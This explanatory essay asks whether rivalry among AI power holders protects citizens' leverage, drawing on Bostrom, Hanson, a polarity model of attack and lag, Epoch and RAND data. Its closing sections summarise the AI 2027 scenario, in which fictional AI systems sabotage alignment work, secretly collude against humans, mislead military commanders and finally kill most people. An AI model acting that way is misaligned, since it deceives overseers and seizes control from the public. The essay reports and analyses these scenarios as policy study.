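# One AI leader or several: does rivalry among power holders protect citizens?

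## Citizen leverage and the two kinds of AI future

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to put pressure on their rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service, votes or purchases, or by revolting. It exists because rulers have always needed many people to staff tax offices, drive trains, fight and buy products. AI systems that could do the work, fighting and administration would reduce that need, and therefore citizens' leverage.

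Writers who expect such systems disagree about who would control them. Some describe a single company, state or AI system gaining power over all the rest, while others describe several competing without any winning outright. Here, a power holder is any person, company, state or AI system that can make large decisions others must live with. Does it matter to citizens whether there is one power holder or several?

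Citizens can be powerless even when several rulers share power, so the number of power holders does not settle the question by itself. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, described a range of outcomes when Qureshi interviewed her in December 2025. At one end, a handful of people make the political decisions that count. In her milder version, a fairly broad set of organisations makes them, but elections still stop mattering much. It remains unclear whether rivalry among rulers gives any of them a reason to care what citizens want.

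### What people can withhold

Work is the clearest example of citizen leverage. When train drivers strike, both the operator and the transport minister quickly have a problem. Withholding taxes is less visible. A plumber who takes cash and keeps the job off the books costs the treasury a little, and a whole trade that does the same costs it a lot. A reservist who ignores a call-up letter leaves a gap in a unit. Voters can remove a mayor who closed the library. Customers have leverage over companies because they can take their business elsewhere, as when a family switches banks after a rise in fees. As a last resort, people can revolt, which on a small scale can mean blocking the main road until the council gives way.

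These forms of leverage depend on one another. A president who loses an election could stay in office if nobody were needed to type the decrees, guard the palace or collect the revenue. Hadshar similarly argues that large undertakings, such as a coup, an invasion or a company of Amazon's size, need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. AI systems that follow the instructions of a small group would remove the limit set by those refusals.

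Labour is the core of Hadshar's argument. A state can imprison workers but cannot confiscate their ability to work, so nearly everyone has something of value to withhold. If AI systems do everything of economic value, most people lose this leverage. They also lose leverage as taxpayers, because a government that draws its revenue from the AI sector depends less on their taxes. Hadshar compares such a government to oil-rich autocracies whose rulers live off oil revenue. The loss of voting power is subtler, since she does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines elections continuing while biased AI systems help the parties choose the candidates, the candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

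How far this goes depends on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a bleak case in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to roughly the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. As a counterpoint, the summary quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that smart machines will always complement some workers. Those who work well with machines would grow very rich and employ many of the others in something like personal service.

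Cowen may be right about incomes, but citizens' leverage would still change, because a rail strike can stop a city while a personal trainer who stops work inconveniences one client. Citizens' leverage as customers also depends on earnings, since people without wages can spend only what they own or are given.

The literature on revolt is thinner. In the forum thread *A world of competing human emulations*, one commenter argues that the possibility of an uprising does much to keep modern democracies stable. The commenter worries that copied human minds on private servers could not rise up, so governments would drift towards the interests of those who can influence them. The same reasoning would apply to people facing an automated police force, though a forum comment is an argument rather than evidence.

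All of this is a forecast about AI systems much more capable than those available to Hadshar. She told Qureshi that if AI never advanced past its late-2025 level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not very much about extreme concentration.

### The vocabulary of one and many

In a unipolar world, a single power holder can overrule or shut out all the others. In a multipolar world, several compete and none can overrule the rest. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two as ends of a spectrum. At one end, a single global authority controls a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost any mental task. At the other, many AI agents, people and institutions cooperate under shared rules. A few governments that each run a national AI project would fall somewhere in the middle.

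The discussion began with the case of a single power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The short note, which a journal printed in 2006, uses the word "multipolar" once, to describe a world of opposing powers in which someone might try to create a singleton by force.

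Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He says the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what a singleton does, so having one decision-making body at the top does not mean citizens have no say. He also counts a singleton among the possible defences against domination by a few, because one formed in time could stop a state or an elite group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. But he warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

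One power might get to the top by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the phrase to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds similar ideas in older military thought. In the first years of the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Whether that lead was decisive is debatable, but the episode shows why Bostrom distinguished the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. The advantage also depends on circumstances. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology powerful enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

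*Superintelligence* also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, the other end of the spectrum. In the reading group's summary, these are scenarios where no single agent takes over the world, and they take extra work to forecast because one has to know how the agents would interact. The chapter's outlook is not optimistic. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises the next part of the chapter, includes the possibility that competition favours artificial minds with no conscious experience, so that an advanced civilisation continues with nobody to benefit from it.

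The best-known advocate of the many-power view was the economist Robin Hanson. He had argued with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky since late 2008, in exchanges later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought that improbable. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future with a great many minds, in which engineers scan human brains, run the copies on fast computers, and train and duplicate them by the million. These copies, or "ems", displace humans in most jobs. They compete with one another and earn subsistence wages, while retired humans live off capital that grows very fast.

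Nobody rules the world in Hanson's scenario, yet humans have lost all their leverage as workers. They live well as long as their property rights hold in the new economy.

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, compares AI systems to firms, cities and nations, which are already more powerful than any individual but are mostly kept in check by law, competition, social norms and politics. People who feel hurt by an organisation can reduce their dealings with it, and others can punish it or exclude it from their coalitions. He sees no clear reason for these mechanisms to stop working when the organisations contain AI, unless one system suddenly outgrows all the rest. One weakness of the analogy is that the organisations he has in mind consist of people and sell to people. His argument also requires the many AI systems to remain rivals. Yudkowsky expects them to merge into one,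 which Hanson has called implausible.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes in detail how humanity could die out in a world with many powers, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Its stories cover both slow and fast "take-offs", the period in which AI rises to dominance, but leave out unipolar ones. In one story, the Production Web, companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind those that do.

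Those stories depend on delegation, which means handing AI systems decisions as well as tasks. A company that uses software to draft invoices has automated a task, but it has delegated decisions if the software also chooses which suppliers to pay late and which staff to dismiss. Delegation affects citizens' leverage because they press their claims on whoever decides. A strike committee can bargain with a manager who fears for the quarter's results, but it has much less leverage if the manager only passes on a system's decisions.

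A last term, alignment, is the degree to which an AI system does what its user or owner intends. Some authors, including the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, instead use it to mean agreement with humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who named the question of one superintelligence or several "the polarity problem", ask the reader to suppose that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned in that sense. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity, and humans may hold some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. They tentatively judge the second outcome safer, but warn that humans could become civilian casualties in long wars among the systems.

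That argument assumes the AI systems themselves hold the power. If they obey their owners instead, alignment works against citizens, because a perfectly aligned system will help its owner ignore the public as faithfully as it helps with anything else. This is presumably why *Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about a coming "crisis of human irrelevance", proposes aligning AI directly to individual users as one remedy.

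### Two claims about rivalry

This leads to two opposed claims about multipolar worlds. The first is that rivals need ordinary people's support to beat one another, so they have to offer citizens rights, goods or a say. The second is that rivals who keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to those who let AI systems decide, so every rival hands over control faster than it would if it stood alone.

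Both claims involve competition, but of different kinds. Power holders can compete for citizens, as parties do at elections, companies do when they want customers, and states do when they want migrants. Citizens can then reward one side by choosing it or punish another by leaving. Power holders can also compete against rivals on capability, as armies do in war and companies do when they take market share by producing more cheaply or inventing sooner. Citizens may gain or lose a great deal from this second kind of competition, but power holders don't have to win them over unless citizens supply something needed to compete.

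Familiar accounts of checks and balances mix the two, so the difference is easy to miss. Bostrom's note lists what can happen to a badly run state in a world of many states. Some of its people might emigrate, other states might overtake or invade it, and the example of happier societies might inspire reform or revolution. Only emigration makes states compete for citizens in the strict sense, and it works only where another country wants the emigrants. Revolution needs a population that can still revolt. Overtaking and invasion are contests of capability. They penalise weak or poor states, which in the past were often the ones that wasted their people's abilities. A state that neglected its people but ran a superb automated economy would have little to fear from such contests.

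Market share can be of either kind, depending on what the winner needed and from whom. A phone company can gain it by pleasing its customers, or by cutting costs, buying a competitor or selling mainly to other businesses.

Military rivalry over AI comes closest to a pure contest of capability. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that whichever country leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. In his account, the advantage comes from the technology. A population's loyalty might still matter, for instance through the votes that fund the race, but it would not decide the outcome.

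For much of modern history the two kinds of competition overlapped, because a state that wanted to beat its neighbours needed large numbers of soldiers, taxpayers and factory workers. This is why the evidence on how people won the vote is relevant to AI. A government that must raise a million recruits has to consider what they will ask for in return, but it has less reason to do so if it fights with drones and data centres, which depend on chips and electricity. The courting claim therefore depends on whether there are contests in which ordinary people still supply something that rivals cannot get elsewhere. The delegation claim assumes less, since it requires only that a rival who lets AI systems decide gains an advantage over one who does not.

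## How to count the powers, and what decides their number

Rivalry requires at least two powers, and their number depends on what one counts. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Anthropic first among developers, OpenAI second and Meta third. Counting companies gives three competing powers, but counting states gives only one, because all three companies are American. Counting the power holders within each company or state could give more, since a company's chief executive, board and large shareholders may be able to overrule one another, as may the president, Congress and the courts within the American state. If AI systems themselves came to hold power, the number would also depend on whether they act together. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and these are a single power if they always act together.

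We therefore can't say whether there is one power or several until we choose which level to count: companies, offices within a state, states or AI systems. Once we have chosen, the terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" work as before.

### Four hard cases

If two rival states have equally good AI, and each has a ruler whom no court, parliament or general can stop, power is multipolar among the states but unipolar inside each one. A baker whose shop the ruler wants to demolish has nobody at home to turn to. The other state might help her by offering asylum, or by posing such a threat that her own ruler needs her work and taxes. Otherwise the rivalry doesn't help her, and it may give the ruler a reason to demand more from her.

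Suppose that three AI companies compete for customers, but a minister can order any of them to withdraw a product or hand over a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The companies still compete on price, and if one treats a customer badly, the customer can go to another. But if the minister tells all three to refuse someone, that person cannot turn to a competitor. So there is one power on the matters the minister cares about. This assumes that the minister can actually control the companies. If the ministry has no staff who understand the systems, it may sign whatever the companies propose, and a country that is unipolar by law would in practice have three powers.

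Two AI systems that strike a deal and act as one are harder to classify, and much depends on whether either could back out. Firms in a price-fixing cartel remain separate powers because each can gain by undercutting the others, which is why many cartels collapse. If two AI systems could rewrite themselves so that both pursued the agreed aims, neither would have any reason to defect, and everyone else would face a single power. Outsiders might not be able to tell a fragile deal from a permanent one.

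With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, one has to count the models separately from the chips that run them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 (*Open-weight models*) that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the best models of a given date within a year. But millions of copies doing the work of an economy would need far more chips than hobbyists own. If a few firms own those chips, they can decide who gets to use the model at scale, and at that scale there are only as many powers as chip owners.

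Small-scale harm needs much less computing. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Many people can afford that, so the same open model could give them the power to break into computers while leaving the power to run an economy with a few firms.

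### Attack, defence and delay

Scenario writers often fix the number of powers in advance through their assumptions about how fast AI improves, how far the second developer trails the first, whether it can steal the leader's work, and whether the leader can block its progress. Theft matters because a stolen copy of the weights could close a one-year gap in a day, provided the thief has the chips to run it. Blocking can mean sabotage or a licence requirement for chip exports.

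Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of how the gap and the ability to block a rival interact. Their paper, "The Polarity Problem", counts AI systems, and specifically artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that plan strategically and seek power. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the model an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. Three lengths of time matter:

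- attack time (AT), which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time (DT), which the second system needs to plan and carry out a defence
- lag time (LT), by which the second system starts later than the first

Each system also goes through a takeoff of length TT before it can do either. The leader can attack at TT + AT, and the second system has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. A single power results if the attack comes first. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

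AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader attacks six days after its takeoff, 57 days before its rival's defence could be ready. If the lag is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, the rival's defence is ready on day 18, before the leader can attack, and both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add some uncertainty to these figures and calculate that the probability of ending up with a single power is close to 1 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second.

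The leader wins if defending takes longer than attacking, even with no lag. It also wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, however quick the defence is. The inequality favours the attacker because the defender starts late. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast. Plausible weights on the possible orderings then give at least a 92 per cent chance of a single power. Those weights are made up to show the method, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do provisionally think it likely that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag exceeds the attack time.

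Their evidence for slow defence comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a large system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. The advantage may shift to the defender when both spend much more, because a defender who has repaired nearly every flaw leaves little to exploit. So the evidence supports a single power mainly where the defender has had little time or money.

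It is surprising that takeoff time cancels out, because Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover" point, after which progress speeds up, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead gets there three months before its follower reaches the crossover, and so has a decisive strategic advantage. The model gives a different result because it assumes that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival and always fails against a defended one, whatever their relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again if success depended on relative capability. That assumption seems more realistic, at least for a contest that involves factories and armies as well as software.

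A leader that could win might still hold back. In a fuller version of the model, each system weighs its chance of success against the consequences of failure, such as lost trade or retaliation. If failure has no consequences, the leader attacks whenever it sees any chance of winning. Additional rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to divide its resources and satisfy the inequality against each one. Uncertainty about who leads also favours several powers. A system that may be second is better off defending, because the real leader could strike while it is preparing its own attack. This reverses the familiar advice that rivals should reveal their strength to avoid war.

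Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome, but they do not conclude that more AGI projects would make people safer. More projects would probably shorten the lag, but they would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building AGI, or to find and disable dangerous systems.

The model also leaves out bargaining, a large omission because war is costly and rivals usually have some deal that both would prefer to it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that rational rivals fight anyway under two conditions identified by the political scientist James Fearon: they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they can't commit to keeping a bargain. They think both would hold between AGIs. A system that gave up resources to the leader would make the leader stronger and the next attack more tempting. If the systems had a great deal to gain from trade, or could inspect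 each other's code, the argument would be weaker, and a deal between two systems would become likely.

### When one project becomes a government

People and states hardly appear in that model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts with them and makes the opposite technical assumption, that the AI does what its developers want. Whoever builds AGI first has to choose the written rules they will align it to. If the project's governing board makes the final decision on what unclear rules mean and whether to change the rules, it controls every system the project builds, including later ones that those systems help build.

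Suppose AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, in an intelligence explosion. The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one. It could still give power away, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. Forethought calls these abilities speculative and thinks they are plausible only if technological progress becomes extremely fast.

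The argument holds only if the project makes rapid progress, sustains it, and does so without much outside help. The last condition is the most relevant to citizens' leverage, because a project that needs new chips every few months also needs people to make, ship and install them, and those people can refuse to do the work.

The number of powers also depends on who owns the AI project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. This holds only if officials notice the company's growing power in time, and the rapid progress behind that growth would also leave them less time to notice. A government project has no stronger authority above it at home. Other states might still preserve the balance by obtaining the model weights, either by threatening war or by withholding components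 essential for making chips.

A consortium of governments would have less to fear from such threats because it would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and it might contain the whole chip supply chain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium if a world government is a serious possibility, because member governments could resist one that turned authoritarian. A company's AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to a governance structure that wasn't designed for political power. With a consortium, there would be fewer powers in the world, but the strongest would contain more offices that could refuse its orders.

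If a coalition of countries led in AI, its internal rules would matter as much as a constitution does. Forethought suggests a coalition of democracies in which each country's share of the votes is fixed in advance. A member then couldn't gain votes by rapidly multiplying its population, which might include digital citizens. If every country had an equal vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that members could negotiate a better one with the help of AGI. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the AI model weights, cut corners on safety or launch a military strike.

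Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that such a project would be desirable overall. It leaves out most of the world partly because going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one. Counting this way may be a fair measure of how many moral views a government takes into account, but it is a poor measure of leverage, because someone outside the coalition has no vote however many people the coalition represents.

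### What a lead is worth

How much a gap in time matters depends on how fast AI is improving when the gap exists. Suppose some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate and the second developer follows the same path as the first after a fixed delay. Then, at any given moment,

capability multiple = 2^(lead / doubling time).

If capability doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead is one doubling ahead, so it has twice its rival's capability. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is four doublings, or 16 times the rival's capability. If it doubles twice a month, the lead is eight doublings, or 256 times.

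| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling twice a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |

People often argue from this that a small lead could become overwhelming once AI speeds up its own development. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the follower's delay is fixed. A follower doesn't have to spend four months repeating what the leader did if it steals the weights, copies a published method or hires the right engineers, and it may never match the leader's progress if it loses access to chips.

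A capability multiple is also not a power multiple. It compares systems on a particular scale, such as the length of the tasks they can finish or the number of researchers they can replace. A laboratory with 256 times as many good researchers will not make discoveries 256 times as fast if they all have to wait for the same few machines. A country with better weapon designs still has to build the weapons, and a country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal because a few surviving warheads would do intolerable damage. Power also depends on territory, money, legal authority and whether other people cooperate.

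Even a modest advantage at finding software flaws might be enough to disable a rival's data centres if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender missed. To judge whether a twofold or 16-fold lead would produce one ruler, one has to know what the leader would do with it and how the rival could respond.

### The gaps in 2026

AI companies have often overtaken one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. These figures are for models, so a stay at the top also ends when a developer replaces its own best model. They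 therefore probably understate how long a single company can remain ahead.

The count by state is much steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The race between companies is close, but the United States has led other countries for more than three years.

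The lag between the best closed models and open models gives a rough idea of how long any developer can keep a capability to itself. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag at around three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For hacking, the kind of attack Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind, the lag looks longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer exercises. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's internal tests of earlier open models. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI published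 an estimate that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. These figures come from different tests and don't establish whether the gap is closing.

A lag measured in months can also hide how large the gap in capability is. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

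These lags are far longer than an attack time of a few days, so the simple inequality would predict a single power. But the model assumes systems that can permanently disempower a rival and would do so, and a benchmark lag shows neither. The public figures also leave out whatever developers have built but not yet let outsiders test. They support the narrower conclusion that competition among companies is close, that the leading state is months ahead, and that those months would matter much more if the doubling time were much shorter than today's.

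### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe what might happen if one developer or several build AGI. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, and sorted them by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it.

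| Development of AGI | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| Centralised: one actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Assumptions about theft and blocking also separate many of these futures. In the first, the United States and its allies restrict access to chips, so a race with many entrants ends with a widening American lead. In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny resources to the other, fail, and end up with roughly equivalent AGI. In The Wild Frontier, chips are easy to get, developers publish powerful models or lose them to thieves, and states face companies, criminals and radicals with AGI of their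 own. In The New '90s, everyone else is more than a year behind because of export controls, strict security against theft, a foreign failure to find another technical route, or some combination of these.

The two halted futures differ in what causes the halt. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty that the United States and China both evade. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China risks war, perhaps over Taiwan, because it fears its rival's lead will become permanent.

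In the table, The New '90s counts as centralised even though many companies develop and use AGI, because the American government directly controls its development. The AGI Coup begins with a few companies in a race, but it counts as a one-actor future because their AI systems coordinate with one another and take control from people. Pavel and colleagues refer to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for a more detailed story of such collusion. In both futures, Pavel and colleagues switch from counting developers to counting whoever is in command.

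The columns sort futures by the power of states. The first is for futures in which American national power rises compared with its position before AGI. Pavel and colleagues consider the well-being of citizens, including effects on jobs, only as a related variable in the scenarios where they find it particularly important. In the scenario Authoritarian Advantage, a government replaces low-skilled workers with loyal AI and represses dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. This scenario belongs in the second column because China gains on the United States. A scenario in which an American government did the same to its citizens while outpacing China would belong in the first.

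## What happens to citizens when one power leads

A unipolar world worries people because citizens might have no way to influence the power at the top. The argument has three premises:

1. The leader can stop anyone else from becoming a serious rival.
2. AI systems replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose refusal used to limit what a ruler could do.
3. No outside power can shelter the citizens or arm them.

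If all three are true, how citizens live depends on what the leader wants. A generous leader could pay everyone a comfortable income, but citizens could do nothing if the next leader stopped the payments.

The premise about rivals is more plausible for domestic rivals than for foreign ones. A government can close a domestic company by law, but against a foreign one it has to use export controls, sabotage or war. If the leader is a company, its own government may also be able to limit its advantage. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a government could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its systems, make it offer cheap access to models close to its best, or require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Forethought thinks such rules could make a decisive strategic advantage very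 unlikely if governments applied them well. The rules don't help if the government itself is the leader.

A leader with the best software may still need people for a time to assemble robots, repair power lines and guard buildings, and those people could refuse. But a leader doesn't have to replace everyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that past coups succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A fairly small robot force might therefore be enough to seize power while millions of people still have jobs.

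Whether other states can help citizens depends on how far the leader's advantage extends. If coup leaders control only one state, Davidson and colleagues expect other states could stop them from making their rule permanent, unless the two sides sign a treaty not to interfere with each other. A coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world, leaving nobody outside to help. A foreign power that could help may not want to. It might take in only a few thousand refugees.

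### *AI 2027* up to the vote

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how a race between the United States and China might go. They wrote one ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They present both as forecasts and recommend neither.

The leading developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Other American companies start three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by about six months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models. China's leaders then start to merge the country's best researchers into one project around DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and the American president authorises cyberattacks in return.

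By then, only about 200 people at OpenBrain, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what the company has built. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the executive branch could stop it. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to do so. When the trailing American companies ask in July for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the president already supports OpenBrain.

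Sixty per cent of the public disapproves of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approves. The White House knows this but believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. It offers voters job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the race. Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty produce no agreement.

In September, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work on alignment. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up an Oversight Committee, where officials and company leaders manage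 OpenBrain together. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest, so they still have some leverage even though they contribute little to the research.

The committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Each ending begins with a 6–4 result, in opposite directions.

### The race ending

The majority votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The American public mostly favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they see no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

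By December, cabinet members, generals and the most powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control of their future. In 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, works out what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems have different goals but secretly agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and the commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. The Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing. By the end of the year, factories in zones with few regulations are producing a million robots a month.

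Kokotajlo and colleagues never mention the 2028 presidential election in this ending. People lose their jobs but accept it happily, because Agent-5 manages the transition well and the politicians it advises are generous. In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms race and replace both AI systems with Consensus-1, which the two systems design together. Its goal is supposed to be everyone's flourishing, but it pursues the goals of its designers. People enjoy a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

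### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, public pressure and its own fears lead the committee to slow down. Outside experts join the project and question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts the system down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

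The president responds by shutting down the AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. He does this under the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The companies' leaders cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

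Some people at the top fantasise about taking over the world, but nobody tries, partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The committee then makes a private takeover harder by requiring the full committee to approve any change to the AI's written principles and by letting every member read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI.

These rules help keep the 2028 election mostly fair. The members support different candidates and can't get campaign advice in secret, and one of them might go to the press if the committee took sides, so they give both major parties the same access to the AI. The members are less fair to the public in other ways. The model the project releases in May has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The vice-president is running for president, and when voters ask him who controls the AI systems, he mentions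 a group of experts without giving details. His opponent wants Congress in charge. He replies that Congress would be too slow, which satisfies most people, and he wins easily. Americans have a real choice of president, but they don't get to vote on the rest of the committee.

Meanwhile, DeepCent-2 offers to betray China to Safer-4, the latest American system, which reports the whole discussion to the White House. The two systems agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4, and design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. China's leaders hear only about a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its crackdown. A bloodless coup follows, then elections. Countries join a federal world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously controlled by the United States.

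Chinese citizens get outside help, contrary to the argument that nobody would provide it when there is a single leader. They are free of their rulers because American and Chinese AI systems had planned it for years, and because it suited the United States. Americans have no foreign power to help them if the Oversight Committee turns on them, and they are losing their leverage at home as workers and taxpayers.

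Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open what the committee does with its power. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress. If the committee then split, no faction could turn all the AI systems on its opponents, and control might pass to Congress and eventually to the public. Or ambitious members could purge or buy off the others and rule indefinitely. Some might cling to power because they fear what a superintelligent investigator would find in their past. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would most likely fight this out among themselves in 2028, and that the public might not know the result even in 2030.

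### Whether either ending is still multipolar

Both endings start with two rival states and finish with one dominant power. In the race ending, the United States and China still exist as countries in 2030, but Consensus-1 runs the hardware of both and has no rival. In the slowdown ending, the United States is clearly the dominant state. DeepCent-2 keeps its share of outer space, so the settlement benefits two parties, although a single system enforces it.

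*AI 2027* is therefore a poor test of what a leader does without rivals. Two powers are closely matched during the months when people make the important decisions, and the American one overrides its voters because it fears losing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, likewise describes an arms race in which both countries pursue full automation despite public objections.

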